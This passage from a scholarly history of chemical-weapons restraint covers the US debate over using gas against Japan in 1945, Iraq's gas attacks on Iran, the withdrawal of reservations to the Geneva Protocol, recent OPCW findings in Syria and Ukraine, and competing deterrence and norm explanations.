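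Truman could also have falsely claimed that Japan had used gas first. According to a secret Army report, however, there was little chance of hiding the truth for long behind "a framed incident". Openly breaking Roosevelt's promise would have been risky at home, although support for using gas had risen to nearly 40 per cent since Iwo Jima. Bernstein adds that even Marshall argued only that gas would be useful, not necessary.

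A reader later objected that Bernstein had overlooked the weather, since gas needs almost still air. Bernstein replied that such problems might have deterred some American leaders, but he did not think they had worried Marshall and MacArthur, perhaps because both generals expected to drop the gas from the air well before their troops attacked.

Japan surrendered in August 1945, after the atomic bombs and before the American landing planned for November, so no one had to decide whether to use gas. Bernstein thinks Truman might have approved its use if the fighting had continued into the winter, since he did not share Roosevelt's commitment against gas.

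### Norm, alliance or lack of preparation

In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald cite the American decision not to use gas against Japan as evidence that deterrence cannot explain why states avoid gas. They argue that gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese troops in caves and that "there was no threat of retaliation".

Until Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, fear of German retaliation helped deter the United States from using gas against Japan. Handy rejected Porter's request because of Germany, and Marshall blamed British fear of Germany for the decision not to use gas on Okinawa. Through the alliance, a threat in Europe thus protected Japanese soldiers in the Pacific. Moon similarly argues that American policy as a whole reflected the alliance that controlled it. Fear of retaliation against American or British forces was low only in the roughly fourteen weeks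 between the German and Japanese surrenders, and even then Army planners expected Japan to retaliate in Asia.

Price and Tannenwald are more convincing when they ask why people treated gas as a special weapon. The Chemical Warfare Service also supplied flamethrowers and the incendiary bombs that burned Japanese cities, and commanders used both without a presidential debate about using them first. Gas required a presidential decision because Roosevelt had promised not to use it first, and he had justified that promise by appealing to world opinion. Marshall's argument that gas was no worse than flamethrowers was difficult to refute, but it did not persuade Leahy.

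The lack of preparation in 1942 is harder to interpret. Price and Tannenwald think moral and legal opposition contributed to it, and Bunn cites similar findings by Major Frederic Brown, who studied wartime restraints on gas. Brown concluded that the treaties gave armies "a ready excuse for lack of substantive preparation". The small budgets of the 1930s fit this view, but Congress kept the whole Army short of money then. By 1945 the United States had made more gas than any other country, so unreadiness can explain caution early in the war much better than the decision not to use gas at the end.

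Brown also credits military men's dislike of gas for its non-use. The record of 1945 only partly supports this. Marshall, MacArthur, Stilwell and Porter wanted to use gas, while King and Arnold doubted its value. Of the president's top military advisers, only Leahy objected on moral grounds. He could also remind the others of Roosevelt's public promise, which Truman would have had to break for them to use gas.

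## The Iran–Iraq War and the withdrawal of the reservations

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980 and over the next eight years used more gas than any other army has since 1945. Both countries were parties to the Protocol, which Iran had joined in November 1929 and Iraq in September 1931, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War*. Iran had made no reservation, while Iraq had adopted both French clauses. Neither clause entitled Iraq to use gas first against Iran. Once Iraq had done so, Iran could, on Bunn's reading, invoke Iraq's own reservation and reply with gas.

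### Iraq's attacks, 1983–1988

Iran complained of gas attacks early in the war, but the first well-documented ones came in the second half of 1983, when Iraqi forces used mustard gas in the northern mountains. In early 1984 they dropped tabun on Iranian troops who had captured the Majnoon islands, in the marshes of southern Iraq. This was the first known use of a nerve agent in battle, nearly fifty years after Schrader's accident. Iraq later used sarin as well.

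Iraq turned to gas because it was outnumbered and Iran was sending masses of lightly equipped infantry against Iraqi lines. Gas broke up these assaults. By 1988 Iraqi commanders were also using it to open their own offensives, and that April nerve agents helped them retake the Faw peninsula in about two days.

Iraqi aircraft also bombed towns. In June 1987 they dropped mustard gas on Sardasht, in north-western Iran, killing more than a hundred people. On 16 March 1988 they attacked Halabja, an Iraqi Kurdish town that Iranian troops and Kurdish rebels had just taken, and killed between 3,200 and 5,000 people, nearly all of them civilians. The dead were Iraq's own citizens, so the Protocol did not protect them if it is read as a contract between states.

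Iraq later declared to the United Nations that it had used about 1,800 tonnes of mustard gas, 600 tonnes of sarin and 140 tonnes of tabun. That is at least seven times the amount Italy dropped on Ethiopia. A 1991 CIA estimate put Iranian gas casualties above 50,000, and Iran counts about 100,000 people who needed treatment. Estimates of deaths among Iranian soldiers range from about 5,000 to 20,000, and the higher figure is hard to check. Many survivors still have damaged lungs and eyes.

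### The United Nations and the great powers

The UN secretary-general sent medical and chemical experts to Iran in March 1984. They confirmed the use of mustard gas and tabun, but their report did not name the user, and the Security Council issued a statement that condemned the use of chemical weapons without mentioning Iraq. After another mission in 1986, the experts concluded that Iraqi forces had used gas against Iranian troops, and in March the Council's president issued a statement that named Iraq. The Council imposed no penalty. In May 1988, two months after Halabja, it passed Resolution 612, which condemned the use of gas in the war and told both sides to refrain from it in future.

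Most of the governments that could have put pressure on Iraq did not want Iran to win. The United States publicly accused Iraq of using gas in March 1984 and restored full diplomatic relations with it that November. The Soviet Union and France kept selling arms to Iraq. Western firms, especially West German ones, had supplied chemicals and equipment for Iraq's poison gas plants. In 1985 a group of governments led by Australia began coordinating their controls on such exports, a modest version of what Burton had proposed at Geneva sixty years earlier.

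The war also affected the Protocol. Zanders notes that the Protocol supplied the legal basis for the procedure, set up in 1987, under which the secretary-general can investigate alleged use. In January 1989 a conference in Paris reaffirmed the ban and called on states that had not joined to do so, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *Geneva Protocol*. Ten states joined that year by the Dutch database's dates, including North and South Korea, both on 4 January. The Initiative lists both Koreas as having reservations, so the war had evidently not persuaded them to give up the right to retaliate.

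### Whether Iran replied in kind

In July 1988 Tariq Aziz, the Iraqi foreign minister, admitted that Iraq had used gas but claimed that Iran had done so first. If this had been true, Iraq's reservation would have released it from its duty to Iran under the Protocol. The evidence for the claim is poor. UN experts examined Iraqi soldiers in 1987 and found mustard injuries, but could not establish how the men had been exposed. Iraq was firing large amounts of mustard gas near its own lines, so a change of wind or a badly aimed shell would explain many such cases.

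American officials said that Iran had used cyanide at Halabja, partly because some of the dead had blue lips. Suffocation from other causes can also turn lips blue, and tabun contains a cyanide group. Survivors described Iraqi aircraft, and Iran had little reason to gas a town that its own side had just captured.

Iran tried to acquire gas. Its prime minister, Mir-Hossein Mousavi, announced in December 1987 that the country was producing chemical weapons. After joining the Chemical Weapons Convention a decade later, Iran declared that it had built a limited capability late in the war and had given it up after the ceasefire. It has always denied using chemical weapons. Some American analysts suspect that Iranian units fired a few chemical shells, perhaps captured Iraqi ones. Small local attacks are possible, but nobody has produced good evidence of a sustained Iranian gas campaign, although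 Iran had clear legal grounds for one. It is difficult to say how much of this restraint came from a lack of gas. Ayatollah Khomeini, the supreme leader, reportedly objected to gas on religious grounds, and Iran also had a diplomatic interest in remaining the victim.

### The United States joins with half a reservation

The United States had ratified the Protocol on 10 April 1975, nearly fifty years after signing it. President Richard Nixon had decided in 1969 to renounce all use of biological weapons and the first use of lethal chemical ones. In February 1970 the State Department sent Nixon a memorandum on how to turn that policy into law. It reported that 39 of the 84 parties had expressly kept the right to retaliate, and set out three options.

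1. Reserve the right to reply to gas with gas, but not with germ weapons.
2. Copy the broad reservation of France, Britain and the Soviet Union, which covered both.
3. Ratify with no reservation at all.

The State Department and the government's arms control agency preferred the chemical-only reservation, arguing that the broad version would appear to undercut the renunciation of germ warfare that Nixon had just announced. Only the Netherlands already had a chemical-only reservation. The Defense Department wanted the broad version, arguing that a chemical-only clause would leave the United States with fewer rights than the other major powers and give up a bargaining point in the coming talks on biological weapons.

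On the third option, the State Department's lawyers thought, much as Bunn had a year earlier, that the United States could retaliate even without a reservation of its own. In their view, it could invoke the 39 states' reservations against them and treat first use by any of the other 45 as a breach. They still thought an express reservation would be clearer, especially towards the 45.

All three options left out the parties-only clause, which would have been narrower than Nixon's promise not to use gas first against anybody.

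Tear gas was the harder problem. The United States had held since at least 1930 that the Protocol did not cover riot-control agents, and it was then using them, along with herbicides, in Vietnam. The memorandum warned of a "substantial risk" that the International Court of Justice would disagree if asked. The dispute helped delay ratification for five years, until President Gerald Ford renounced the first use of riot-control agents and herbicides in war, with some exceptions for defensive purposes, and the Senate consented. The United States entered the chemical-only reservation. The Federation of American Scientists' list of parties, *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War*, gives Suriname, a former Dutch colony, the same code as the United States.

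### "Never under any circumstances"

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force two weeks before the United States ratified the Protocol. Its parties undertake "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses the same phrase for chemical weapons and also bans their use. Zanders explains that each party to these conventions commits itself separately, so one state's violation does not release another from its obligations, whereas under the Protocol it could.

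A right to retaliate with biological weapons makes no sense for a state that has promised never to have any. However, the main article of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention use, so a government that kept its old reservation to the Protocol could appear to be keeping a loophole. The Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly prohibits use and allows no reservations to its articles, so governments could not reserve a right to retaliate as France had when it ratified the Protocol in 1926.

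The United States gave up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons late in the negotiations. For years it had wanted to keep that right, and to keep a small part of its stockpile until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined the convention. In May 1991, a few weeks after the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush announced that the country would renounce any use of chemical weapons, including in retaliation, once the convention came into force, which it did in April 1997.

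Ireland had withdrawn its reservations to the Protocol in 1972, and Australia did so in 1986. The three powers whose clauses had served as the model took longer:

| State | Reservation made | Reservation withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1926 | 1996 |
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 1928 | By a law of December 2000 |
| Britain | 1930 | 1991 for germ weapons; 2002 for the rest |

Britain withdrew its reservation in two steps, giving up the right to retaliate first with biological weapons and later with chemical weapons, in each case after the convention banning them had been concluded or had entered into force. The first step came in 1991, sixteen years after Britain joined the biological convention, so it had no practical effect on what Britain could lawfully do.

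### The remaining reservations

The Nuclear Threat Initiative names 23 states that still hold reservations: Algeria, Angola, Bahrain, Bangladesh, Cambodia, China, Fiji, India, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Kuwait, Libya, Nigeria, North Korea, Papua New Guinea, Serbia, the Solomon Islands, South Korea, Syria, Thailand, the United States and Vietnam. An undated version of the Initiative's *Geneva Protocol* adds Portugal and leaves out Cambodia, the Solomon Islands and Thailand. Neither list is wholly reliable. The longer one comes from a page that the Initiative stopped updating in April 2026 and that still shows Honduras outside the treaty, although Honduras had joined ten months before the updates stopped.

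All of these states except Israel and North Korea are parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids them to use gas even in retaliation, so their reservations no longer have any practical effect. Israel signed the convention but did not ratify it, and North Korea never signed. Israel's reservation, made when it joined the Protocol in 1969, is also wider than the French model, because it ends Israel's duty towards an enemy state if irregular groups or individuals operating from that state's territory use gas. Zanders reports that most governments and lawyers now regard the Protocol as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined. If custom forbids all use, Israel and North Korea have no right to retaliate with gas either, but a state that has kept its reservation for decades can argue that it never accepted such a strict rule.

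The UN General Assembly regularly asks the remaining states to withdraw their reservations. *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2004) passed by 179 votes to none with five abstentions, and the 2024 resolution of the same title passed by 181 to none with two abstentions. The 2024 resolution also asked the secretary-general to report to the General Assembly at the session that opened in September 2026. Israel and the United States abstained when a committee approved the 2024 draft, according to a United Nations press release. Every other state on the Initiative's list that took part in the committee vote must therefore have supported a call to withdraw its own reservation. Presumably these governments see little disadvantage in supporting the call and little urgency in acting on it.

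New parties no longer reserve the right to retaliate. Honduras acceded on 18 June 2025 and Andorra on 28 April 2026, both without reservations, bringing the total to 148 parties.

### The ban in 2025 and 2026

Syria joined the Protocol in 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and its government kept using gas in its civil war. In March 2026 Ukraine welcomed a fifth report by investigators of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, on an incident at Kafr Zeita (Ukraine, 2026). The OPCW (2026) also reported new evidence that the former Syrian regime, which fell in December 2024, had concealed the extent of its programme. A sample taken at one undeclared site in August 2025 had contained a chemical warfare agent.

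In Ukraine the disputed weapon is mainly tear gas, which the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for policing but forbids as a method of warfare. The OPCW (2025) found the riot-control agent CS in every grenade that Ukraine had collected from dugouts at two front-line positions. In an OPCW (2025) statement, its director-general, Fernando Arias, called this the second confirmed instance on the front in the Dnipropetrovsk region. That June the OPCW (2025) reported on an incident near the village of Mariivka. Its laboratories found CS in seven samples, including the remains of a drone, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples*. The second report did not identify who had used the gas, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*.

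Dutch and German intelligence went further in July 2025, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *European spy agencies accuse Russia of widespread chemical weapons usage in Ukraine* (2025). They called the use of tear gas "standard practice" for Russian forces and said those forces also used chloropicrin, a First World War choking agent that can kill in high doses. They said Russian forces used the chemicals to drive soldiers out of cover so that ordinary weapons could kill them.

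On 17 November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation of a grenade that a drone had dropped into a trench in September 2024. *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (Meduza, 2026) describes it as the first investigation to link CS to the Russian military. Ukraine counts about 14,000 similar incidents since 2022, and says that soldiers needed medical attention in 3,000 of them. *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that the OPCW confirmed that the investigation's methods met its technical standards, and that 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia on 25 November to stop. Confirming the methods does not amount to endorsing the conclusion. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy dismissed the investigation,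 saying it relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel.

Russia denies using banned munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia* (2026). If the accusation were true, the reservation that Moscow held until 2000 would have released Russia from its duty to Ukraine under the Protocol. The Chemical Weapons Convention would still prohibit Russia from using chemical weapons in response.

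## Deterrence, norm or other causes: the cases compared

Italy, Japan and Iraq each used gas on a large scale after 1925, against enemies that had none when the attacks began. Nearly every power that held back had reason to fear gas retaliation against its cities, its troops or an ally. This pattern favours deterrence as the explanation. But the victims were also poorer and worse equipped than the other belligerents, and their attackers often despised them, so other explanations fit many of the same facts.

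The table covers the main decisions on first use. The Soviet Union appears only as a possible victim because historians have little evidence of what its leaders considered.

| Attacker and enemy | Could the victim or its allies reply in kind? | Did the Protocol bind the attacker towards this enemy? | Was the attacker ready? | Did its leaders expect gas to help? | Did it use gas? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
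| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | China could not; the United States threatened to from 1942 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan against the United States and Britain, 1941–45 | Yes | No | Partly | In some battles | No, apart from a few local incidents |
| Germany against Poland and France, 1939–40 | Yes, mainly Britain and France | Yes | Poorly | Little | No |
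| Britain against a German landing, 1940 | Yes | Yes | Barely | Yes | No, but the Germans never landed |
| Germany against the Soviet Union, 1941–45 | Yes, and Britain had promised to join in | Yes | Increasingly | In places | No, apart from disputed reports from Kerch |
| Germany against the Normandy landing, 1944 | Yes | Towards Britain, not the United States | Yes, with nerve agents | Probably | No |
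| Britain against German cities, 1944 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Churchill did, his Chiefs of Staff did not | No |
| United States against Japan, to May 1945 | Germany could; Japan only a little | No, but Roosevelt had made a pledge | Large stocks, few near Japan | Some commanders did | No |
| United States against Japan, May–August 1945 | Mainly against Chinese civilians | No, but the pledge stood | Large stocks, few near Japan | Marshall did, King and Arnold doubted it | No, but the war ended before anyone decided |
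| Iraq against Iran, 1983–88 | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Iran against Iraq, 1983–88 | Yes | Not after Iraq had used gas | Barely | Unclear | No good evidence of sustained use |

Across these cases, the use of gas matches the victim's ability to retaliate in kind more closely than any other factor. It matches the Protocol's obligations badly, since Italy and Iraq used gas despite their obligations to their victims, while Japan and the United States had no such obligations to each other and did not use it. Having gas ready seems to have been necessary for using it but not enough, because Britain and Germany both had ample stocks by 1944 and did not use them against each other.

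The First World War fits the same pattern, at least at the start. Germany released chlorine at Ypres when the Allies had none to use, and the British took five months to reply. After that both sides could retaliate, yet they went on using gas for three years. Fear of retaliation may keep a government from starting gas warfare, but it did not make either side stop once both were using gas.

### A condition for restraint

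A government that considers using gas first can compare what it hopes to gain with what it expects to lose. It refrains when

G < p × C + N

Here G is the gain the government expects over fighting on without gas, p is the chance that the enemy or another power replies with gas, and C is the harm from that reply. N is the disadvantage of breaking the norm, including the leaders' own distaste, anger at home and abroad, and any sanctions. All four are the government's beliefs at the time and may be wrong. The numbers below are invented, since nobody has measured these quantities.

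| Invented example | G | p | C | p × C | N | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935 | 10 | 0.05 | 40 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Gain exceeds cost: uses gas |
| Germany in Normandy, 1944 | 30 | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 3 | 93 | Cost exceeds gain: refrains |

Germany would gain three times as much as Italy and still refrains, although the norm's penalty is the same for both. The penalty would have had to exceed 8 to stop Italy. Germany would have refrained even without the norm. It would also have refrained if its leaders had put the chance of a reply at only 0.3, because the expected loss would then be 33. A threat of a terrible enough reply can therefore deter a side that only partly believes it. This is one reason not to dismiss Churchill's promise to Stalin, even though Britain might well have hesitated to keep it.

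The consequences of breaking the norm can change from week to week, as Mussolini's pauses in the bombing during foreign protests suggest. The risk of an oil embargo had changed even though he presumably disliked gas no more than before.

The United States in June 1945 is a harder case. Suppose using gas was worth 14 to the Americans, and there was an even chance that Japan would reply against Chinese civilians, which Washington would have counted as a loss of 8. The expected loss from a reply is 4, so breaking the norm had to count as a loss of more than 10 to keep the Americans from using gas. In the first example, Italy's attack implied a loss below 8 for breaking the norm. Either the norm mattered more to American leaders than to Mussolini, which is likely given Roosevelt's public promise, or one of the guesses is wrong.

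A government may also hold back without anyone weighing the options, because the choice never reaches the person who could make it. The condition treats a government as one person who weighs them, but Roosevelt's planners apparently never wrote the papers that would have put the choice to him, and Marshall's proposal never reached Truman.

### Fear of retaliation

If deterrence explains non-use, governments should use gas when they expect no retaliation and avoid it when they expect damaging retaliation. Scholars usually cite Moon (1984), *Chemical weapons and deterrence*, for this explanation. Soldiers also commonly held this view. In *The Proliferation of Chemical Weapons*, Weekly (1989), an American officer at the Army War College, credits the record of no first use more to mutual fear of retaliation than to the Protocol.

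Japan's conduct supports this explanation best, because one army behaved in two ways in the same years. It also explains Germany's restraint in Normandy better than any other explanation does. General Ochsner, who had asked for irritant gas at Kerch, wrote in a 1949 study for the US Army that Allied air superiority was by then overwhelming. Leaving moral and political considerations aside, he thought starting gas warfare "might have had incalculable consequences for our homeland". He wrote this after the war, but he had spent his career on gas and had little reason to invent an excuse for not using it.

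Price and Tannenwald list wars in which a power capable of using gas did not, although in their view it faced no threat of a reply in kind: the Spanish Civil War, Korea, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, Vietnam, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. If deterrence were the only restraint, these powers should have been free to use gas. Meselson (1990), in *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection*, makes the same point more broadly. Armies quickly adopted the machine gun, the tank, the aircraft and the submarine after the First World War, but they used gas in only a few of the roughly 200 wars fought between 1918 and 1990.

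Some cases on this list are less clear than they look. The United States used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union, which had gas, supported America's enemies there and in Korea. Frederic Brown, in his 1968 book, did not think retaliation was a significant restraint in Vietnam, given the enemy's poor supply lines. The biologist Meselson, reviewing the book in *Why Not Poison?* (1969), called that judgement "rather shocking" and asked whether Brown had considered gas rockets or mortar shells landing on Saigon or on American bases. A guerrilla force with a friendly supplier might not need many. Even so, it is hard to believe that fear of retaliation in kind restrained the French in Algeria, and the remaining cases are enough to show that an enemy's weakness does not by itself lead to the use of gas.

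Deterrence also does not explain why governments feared gas more than other kinds of attack, as Price and Tannenwald point out. Britain and Germany each knew that the other could bomb its cities, yet both bombed cities. A satisfactory account must therefore explain what made gas different, besides the harm it could do.

### The gas taboo

A norm should restrain governments even when they do not expect retaliation, so the use of gas by Italy, Japan and Iraq counts against this explanation. Price, who wrote a book on the history of the chemical weapons taboo, and Tannenwald, who studied the nuclear equivalent, argue that the taboo was necessary for the pattern of non-use but was not its only cause, a weaker claim than critics sometimes attribute to them. They argue that without the taboo, armies would probably have added gas to their ordinary stocks and used it without controversy, as they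 did with high explosive.

They explain the violations by a second norm that divided states into civilised and uncivilised. The Hague declaration of 1899 bound its parties only towards one another, and in their view regulating warfare was one of the marks of a "civilised" state at the time. Gas was then unthinkable between European armies but less so in a colony. Italy publicly claimed that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. When the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, defended the use of gas in July 1988, he told Europeans that they were living "on a civilized continent".

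The theory that the norm protected only peoples regarded as civilised fits the three large-scale uses, but it is harder to test because the victims regarded as uncivilised were also unable to retaliate in kind. Two cases separate this theory from deterrence, and both favour deterrence. Germany held back from gas warfare against the Red Army despite Nazi contempt for Russians, and the United States did not use gas on the Japanese, although Americans commonly described them as less than human.

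Price and Tannenwald find better evidence in how attackers talked about gas. In 1915 German officials openly defended it as no more cruel than shattering men with artillery. Iraq did not admit to using gas until the last year of its war, and even then it accepted the general ban while claiming a right to defend its territory. Attackers had stopped arguing that gas was humane, which suggests that the norm had strengthened. Price and Tannenwald group Italy with Iraq, but the evidence does not quite support this, since Mussolini told his delegate at Geneva to claim that the gas disabled men for only a few hours. In private, Churchill in 1944 and Marshall in 1945 repeated the German argument almost word for word. The norm had probably made it embarrassing to defend gas in public long before it changed what leaders thought.

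Horowitz's *Replication Data for: Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* describes a 1944 survey of American enlisted men in Hawai'i. Up to 91 per cent supported using gas against Japan, 24 per cent as a first strike and 67 per cent only in retaliation. Most of the men thus held the position that the French reservation had put into law in 1926. The survey cannot show whether they accepted a norm against first use, feared a Japanese reply, or were repeating the president's announced policy.

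People may also hide their real views on chemical weapons. Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2021), in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, ran three experiments using a method that lets people reveal a sensitive opinion without stating it directly. They found that between 10 and 17 per cent of Americans misreported their view when asked outright. A norm can therefore restrain people who do not share it, if they expect others to disapprove. This may have been true of the British planners of 1944 who worried about what French civilians would think.

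### Military culture and Brown's verdict

In 1997 Jeffrey Legro set out his wider theory, which argued that the culture of national armed forces mattered more than the strength of international norms. He compared three restrictions that governments had accepted or discussed between the wars, on submarine attacks against merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and gas. Only the restriction on gas survived in the European war. In his view, governments kept or broke such rules largely according to whether the weapon suited how their armed forces already wanted to fight. No major army had built its identity around gas as the Royal Air Force had around bombing.

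Military culture explains why few staff officers proposed gas, but it cannot explain why the Japanese army used mustard gas on Chinese troops while forbidding it against Americans. The army had the same doctrine, schools and chief of staff in both cases. Senior soldiers also ignored the supposed culture when gas looked useful. Dill wanted to use it on the English beaches, and Marshall and MacArthur wanted to use it in the Pacific.

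Brown's book connects military attitudes to the law, concluding that legal restraints were "moderately effective, but in an unanticipated sense" (quoted in Bunn). Brown thought the treaties kept public and official attention on the horrors of gas between the wars, which reinforced the dislike many officers already felt, though they did little to stop a leader who wanted to use it. Armies then trained little with gas and bought little of it. When war came, the weapon was not ready and hardly anyone asked for it.

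Officers also had practical reasons for disliking gas. In the First World War it had made heavy demands on transport without replacing any other weapon. Decontaminating a mile of road was a huge task, and troops had to eat, sleep, give orders and fire their weapons in protective gear. Brown concluded that gas worked well if only one side used it, but did not seem worth the trouble once the enemy retaliated.

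Brown gave different weights to these causes in different countries:

- In Britain, he judged, fear of German retaliation was the main restraint, with the Protocol and revulsion against gas behind it.
- In Germany he named fear of retaliation, an early abhorrence of gas among key leaders, and unreadiness that came partly from this abhorrence and partly from the Versailles ban.
- For the United States he blamed military indifference, which had kept forward stocks too small to tempt anyone to strike first.
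- Japan, he thought, gave up its gas largely because it trusted the American promise not to use gas first.

The conclusions about Germany and Japan look doubtful. Legro found no qualms about gas in the German army, and the surviving documents hardly show any. Japan ordered its commanders in December 1941 not to use gas first, eighteen months before Roosevelt made his general pledge in June 1943. The pledge may explain why Japan felt able to stop making gas in 1944, but it cannot explain why Japan initially held back.

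The American case is disputed too. According to Meselson, the official history of the Chemical Warfare Service took the opposite view of Roosevelt's influence, holding that military leaders would have argued with his policy if they had seriously doubted it. Brown also blamed the Joint Chiefs for "procrastination" in the summer of 1945. They may have delayed because they disliked gas or because they were busy planning an invasion. Brown thought that Truman would probably have agreed if the Joint Chiefs had recommended gas unanimously, so by his account the decisive failure was among the generals and admirals. But Leahy's objection, which helped prevent unanimity, was openly moral.

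### Whether gas was worth using

Gas may have gone unused because it was not very effective. The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth weigh how horrible people think a weapon is against how useful armies think it is, and they expect bans to fail when a weapon is useful enough. The historian Bret Devereaux considers usefulness the main factor. He argues that well-trained modern armies get better results by putting the same effort into explosives and movement, so they lose little by giving up gas, while armies that fight more statically still find it tempting.

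Gas works best on crowded, stationary and unprotected targets. On this explanation, armies should use it in trench warfare and against civilians or barefoot infantry, and make little use of it in a war of movement. The Iran–Iraq War fits well, with its long static front and massed infantry attacks. Germany's lack of interest in gas in 1939 and 1940 also fits well, because gas would have slowed its own advance.

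But the Second World War also offered many crowded and fixed targets. Price and Tannenwald mention Dunkirk, Normandy and the Pacific islands, and both Dill and the Japanese General Staff had wanted to use gas against landings. Brown, however, cites an American General Staff study that assessed gas against cave defences less favourably than the Chemical Warfare Service did. Cross (2017), in *Long Ignored*, argues that repeated use against insurgents since the First World War disproves the idea that chemical weapons have no military use. Insurgents usually lack masks, detectors and gas of their own, so the value that Cross identifies depends heavily on who is attacked.

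Low military value and fear of retaliation are also partly the same explanation. When the British planners reported in July 1944 that gas would not help, they meant that it would not help once the Germans had retaliated. A historian who finds the phrase "of no military value" in a wartime file therefore cannot tell from the words alone whether the writer thought gas was ineffective or feared retaliation.

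### "No gas" as a line both sides could see

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling used gas to illustrate focal points, the obvious solutions that people can settle on without negotiating. He argued that if enemies had tried a more complicated limit, such as gas only for the defending side, and misjudged it at the first attempt, they might have ruined any chance of a limit. Focal points partly explain why the limit fell at gas and not at some weight of bombs, which deterrence does not explain.

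Schelling's account predicts that partial limits will not last. Japan's conduct in China fits this prediction, since the army moved from a ban on lethal gas in 1937 to orders to use mustard gas by 1939. But this is only one case, and China's inability to punish the change probably mattered more than the vagueness of the limit.

The account also implies that one breach should end the whole arrangement, but the arrangement survived the incidents at Jasło, on Guadalcanal and at Bari. Each government wanted to keep the limit and chose to treat the incident as an accident or a local lapse. It was not even clear what the rule covered, as the British quarrel with Eisenhower over white phosphorus showed. A limit that depends on this much goodwill is less simple than it looks, and the goodwill lasts only while both sides have something to lose. Weekly quotes a judgement that after Ethiopia the "no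 gas" rule really meant "only a limited amount of gas", so long as it did not threaten to escalate.

### The statistical dispute

In 2019 the political scientists Damir Kovačević, Afrimadona and Martin Claar quantitatively tested deterrence against norms in the journal *Nonproliferation Review*. They used Morrow and Jo's (2006) dataset on compliance with the laws of war and a standard list of interstate wars. Each observation covers one country's conduct towards one enemy in one year, so Germany's conduct towards Britain in 1940 and Britain's towards Germany in 1940 are separate observations.

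The researchers gathered indicators for each explanation, including chemical capability, population, industry, military strength and alliances. They drew on the record of states that had joined the Protocol to measure the strength of the norm, and described their norm measures as experimental. They then used factor analysis, which condenses several related indicators into a few underlying scores, to produce measures for a regression. No democracy in the data used gas on another democracy, and an ordinary regression cannot produce a finite estimate for a factor that predicts the outcome perfectly, so they used a corrected version that can. They found that norms explained non-use better than deterrence did among states that had chemical weapons.

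A reply in the same journal attacked the data. Kovačević and colleagues had written that there were 222 cases of chemical weapons use between 1900 and 2000. The critics went back to the dataset and found that it ended in 1990 and that 222 was the number of country pairs at war, most of which had used no gas at all:

| Morrow and Jo's code | Pairs |
|---|---|
| No violations | 173 |
| Minor violations | 3 |
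| Some major violations | 9 |
| Many violations | 20 |
| Missing data | 17 |
| Total | 222 |

Only the 29 pairs in the two upper categories met Kovačević and colleagues' own threshold. Six of these concerned something other than confirmed gas use, such as expanding bullets, germ weapons and a supposed German gas attack on the Soviet Union in 1945 that, according to the cited history, never happened. The other 23 came from four wars. Eighteen were from the First World War and only two from after 1945, Iraq against Iran in 1983 and Iran against Iraq in 1987. The evidence for the 1987 case is poor, so the correct count may be 22.

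The 222 may be only a slip in describing the data, since the authors did apply a threshold. The small number of independent cases is a more serious problem. Members of an alliance in the First World War did not each decide independently to start a gas war, so the eighteen pairs represent perhaps two or three decisions. The Protocol also did not exist until 1925, so any measure of the norm based on its membership is zero throughout the First World War, when most of the gas attacks took place, and positive afterwards. The regression therefore mostly compares that war with everything later, when armies had changed in many other ways, including having tanks, trucks, radios and better masks.

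The critics proposed military usefulness as the neglected cause but did not test it statistically, and they accepted that the reasons for non-use probably differ from case to case. They also listed every verified first use by a political actor between 1900 and 2019. In that list, use between states was rare even before the Chemical Weapons Convention, while use within states has continued into this century, mostly against civilians. This pattern fits deterrence at least as well as usefulness, because rebels and villagers seldom have gas to retaliate with. It also shows that a norm measured only in wars between states is a narrow one.

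### How fear and the norm reinforced each other

*Patterns of Compliance with the Laws of War during the Twentieth Century* (Morrow, 2014) argues that when both sides ratify a treaty, each comes to expect the other to follow it, and the threat of retaliation enforces that expectation when self-control fails. Morrow and Jo had found that states answer violations with violations, and that treaty law strengthens this response by making clear what counts as a violation. On this reading of the same evidence, law and retaliation worked together to produce the restraint.

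The British and German assurances of September 1939 relied on both the treaty and the threat of retaliation. The treaty defined the forbidden act, and the threat gave each government a reason to avoid it. Neither had to explain what it meant by gas. Without the treaty, each would have had to define the limit itself through a Swiss diplomat in the first week of the war.

The norm also made threats more credible. Roosevelt could promise retaliation "in kind" and expect the public to think it just because most Americans already regarded gas as different from other weapons. He would not have needed a presidential statement to promise a bombing raid in return for another. People who regard gas as an outrage are more willing to retaliate against its use, so the norm raises p as well as N in the condition.

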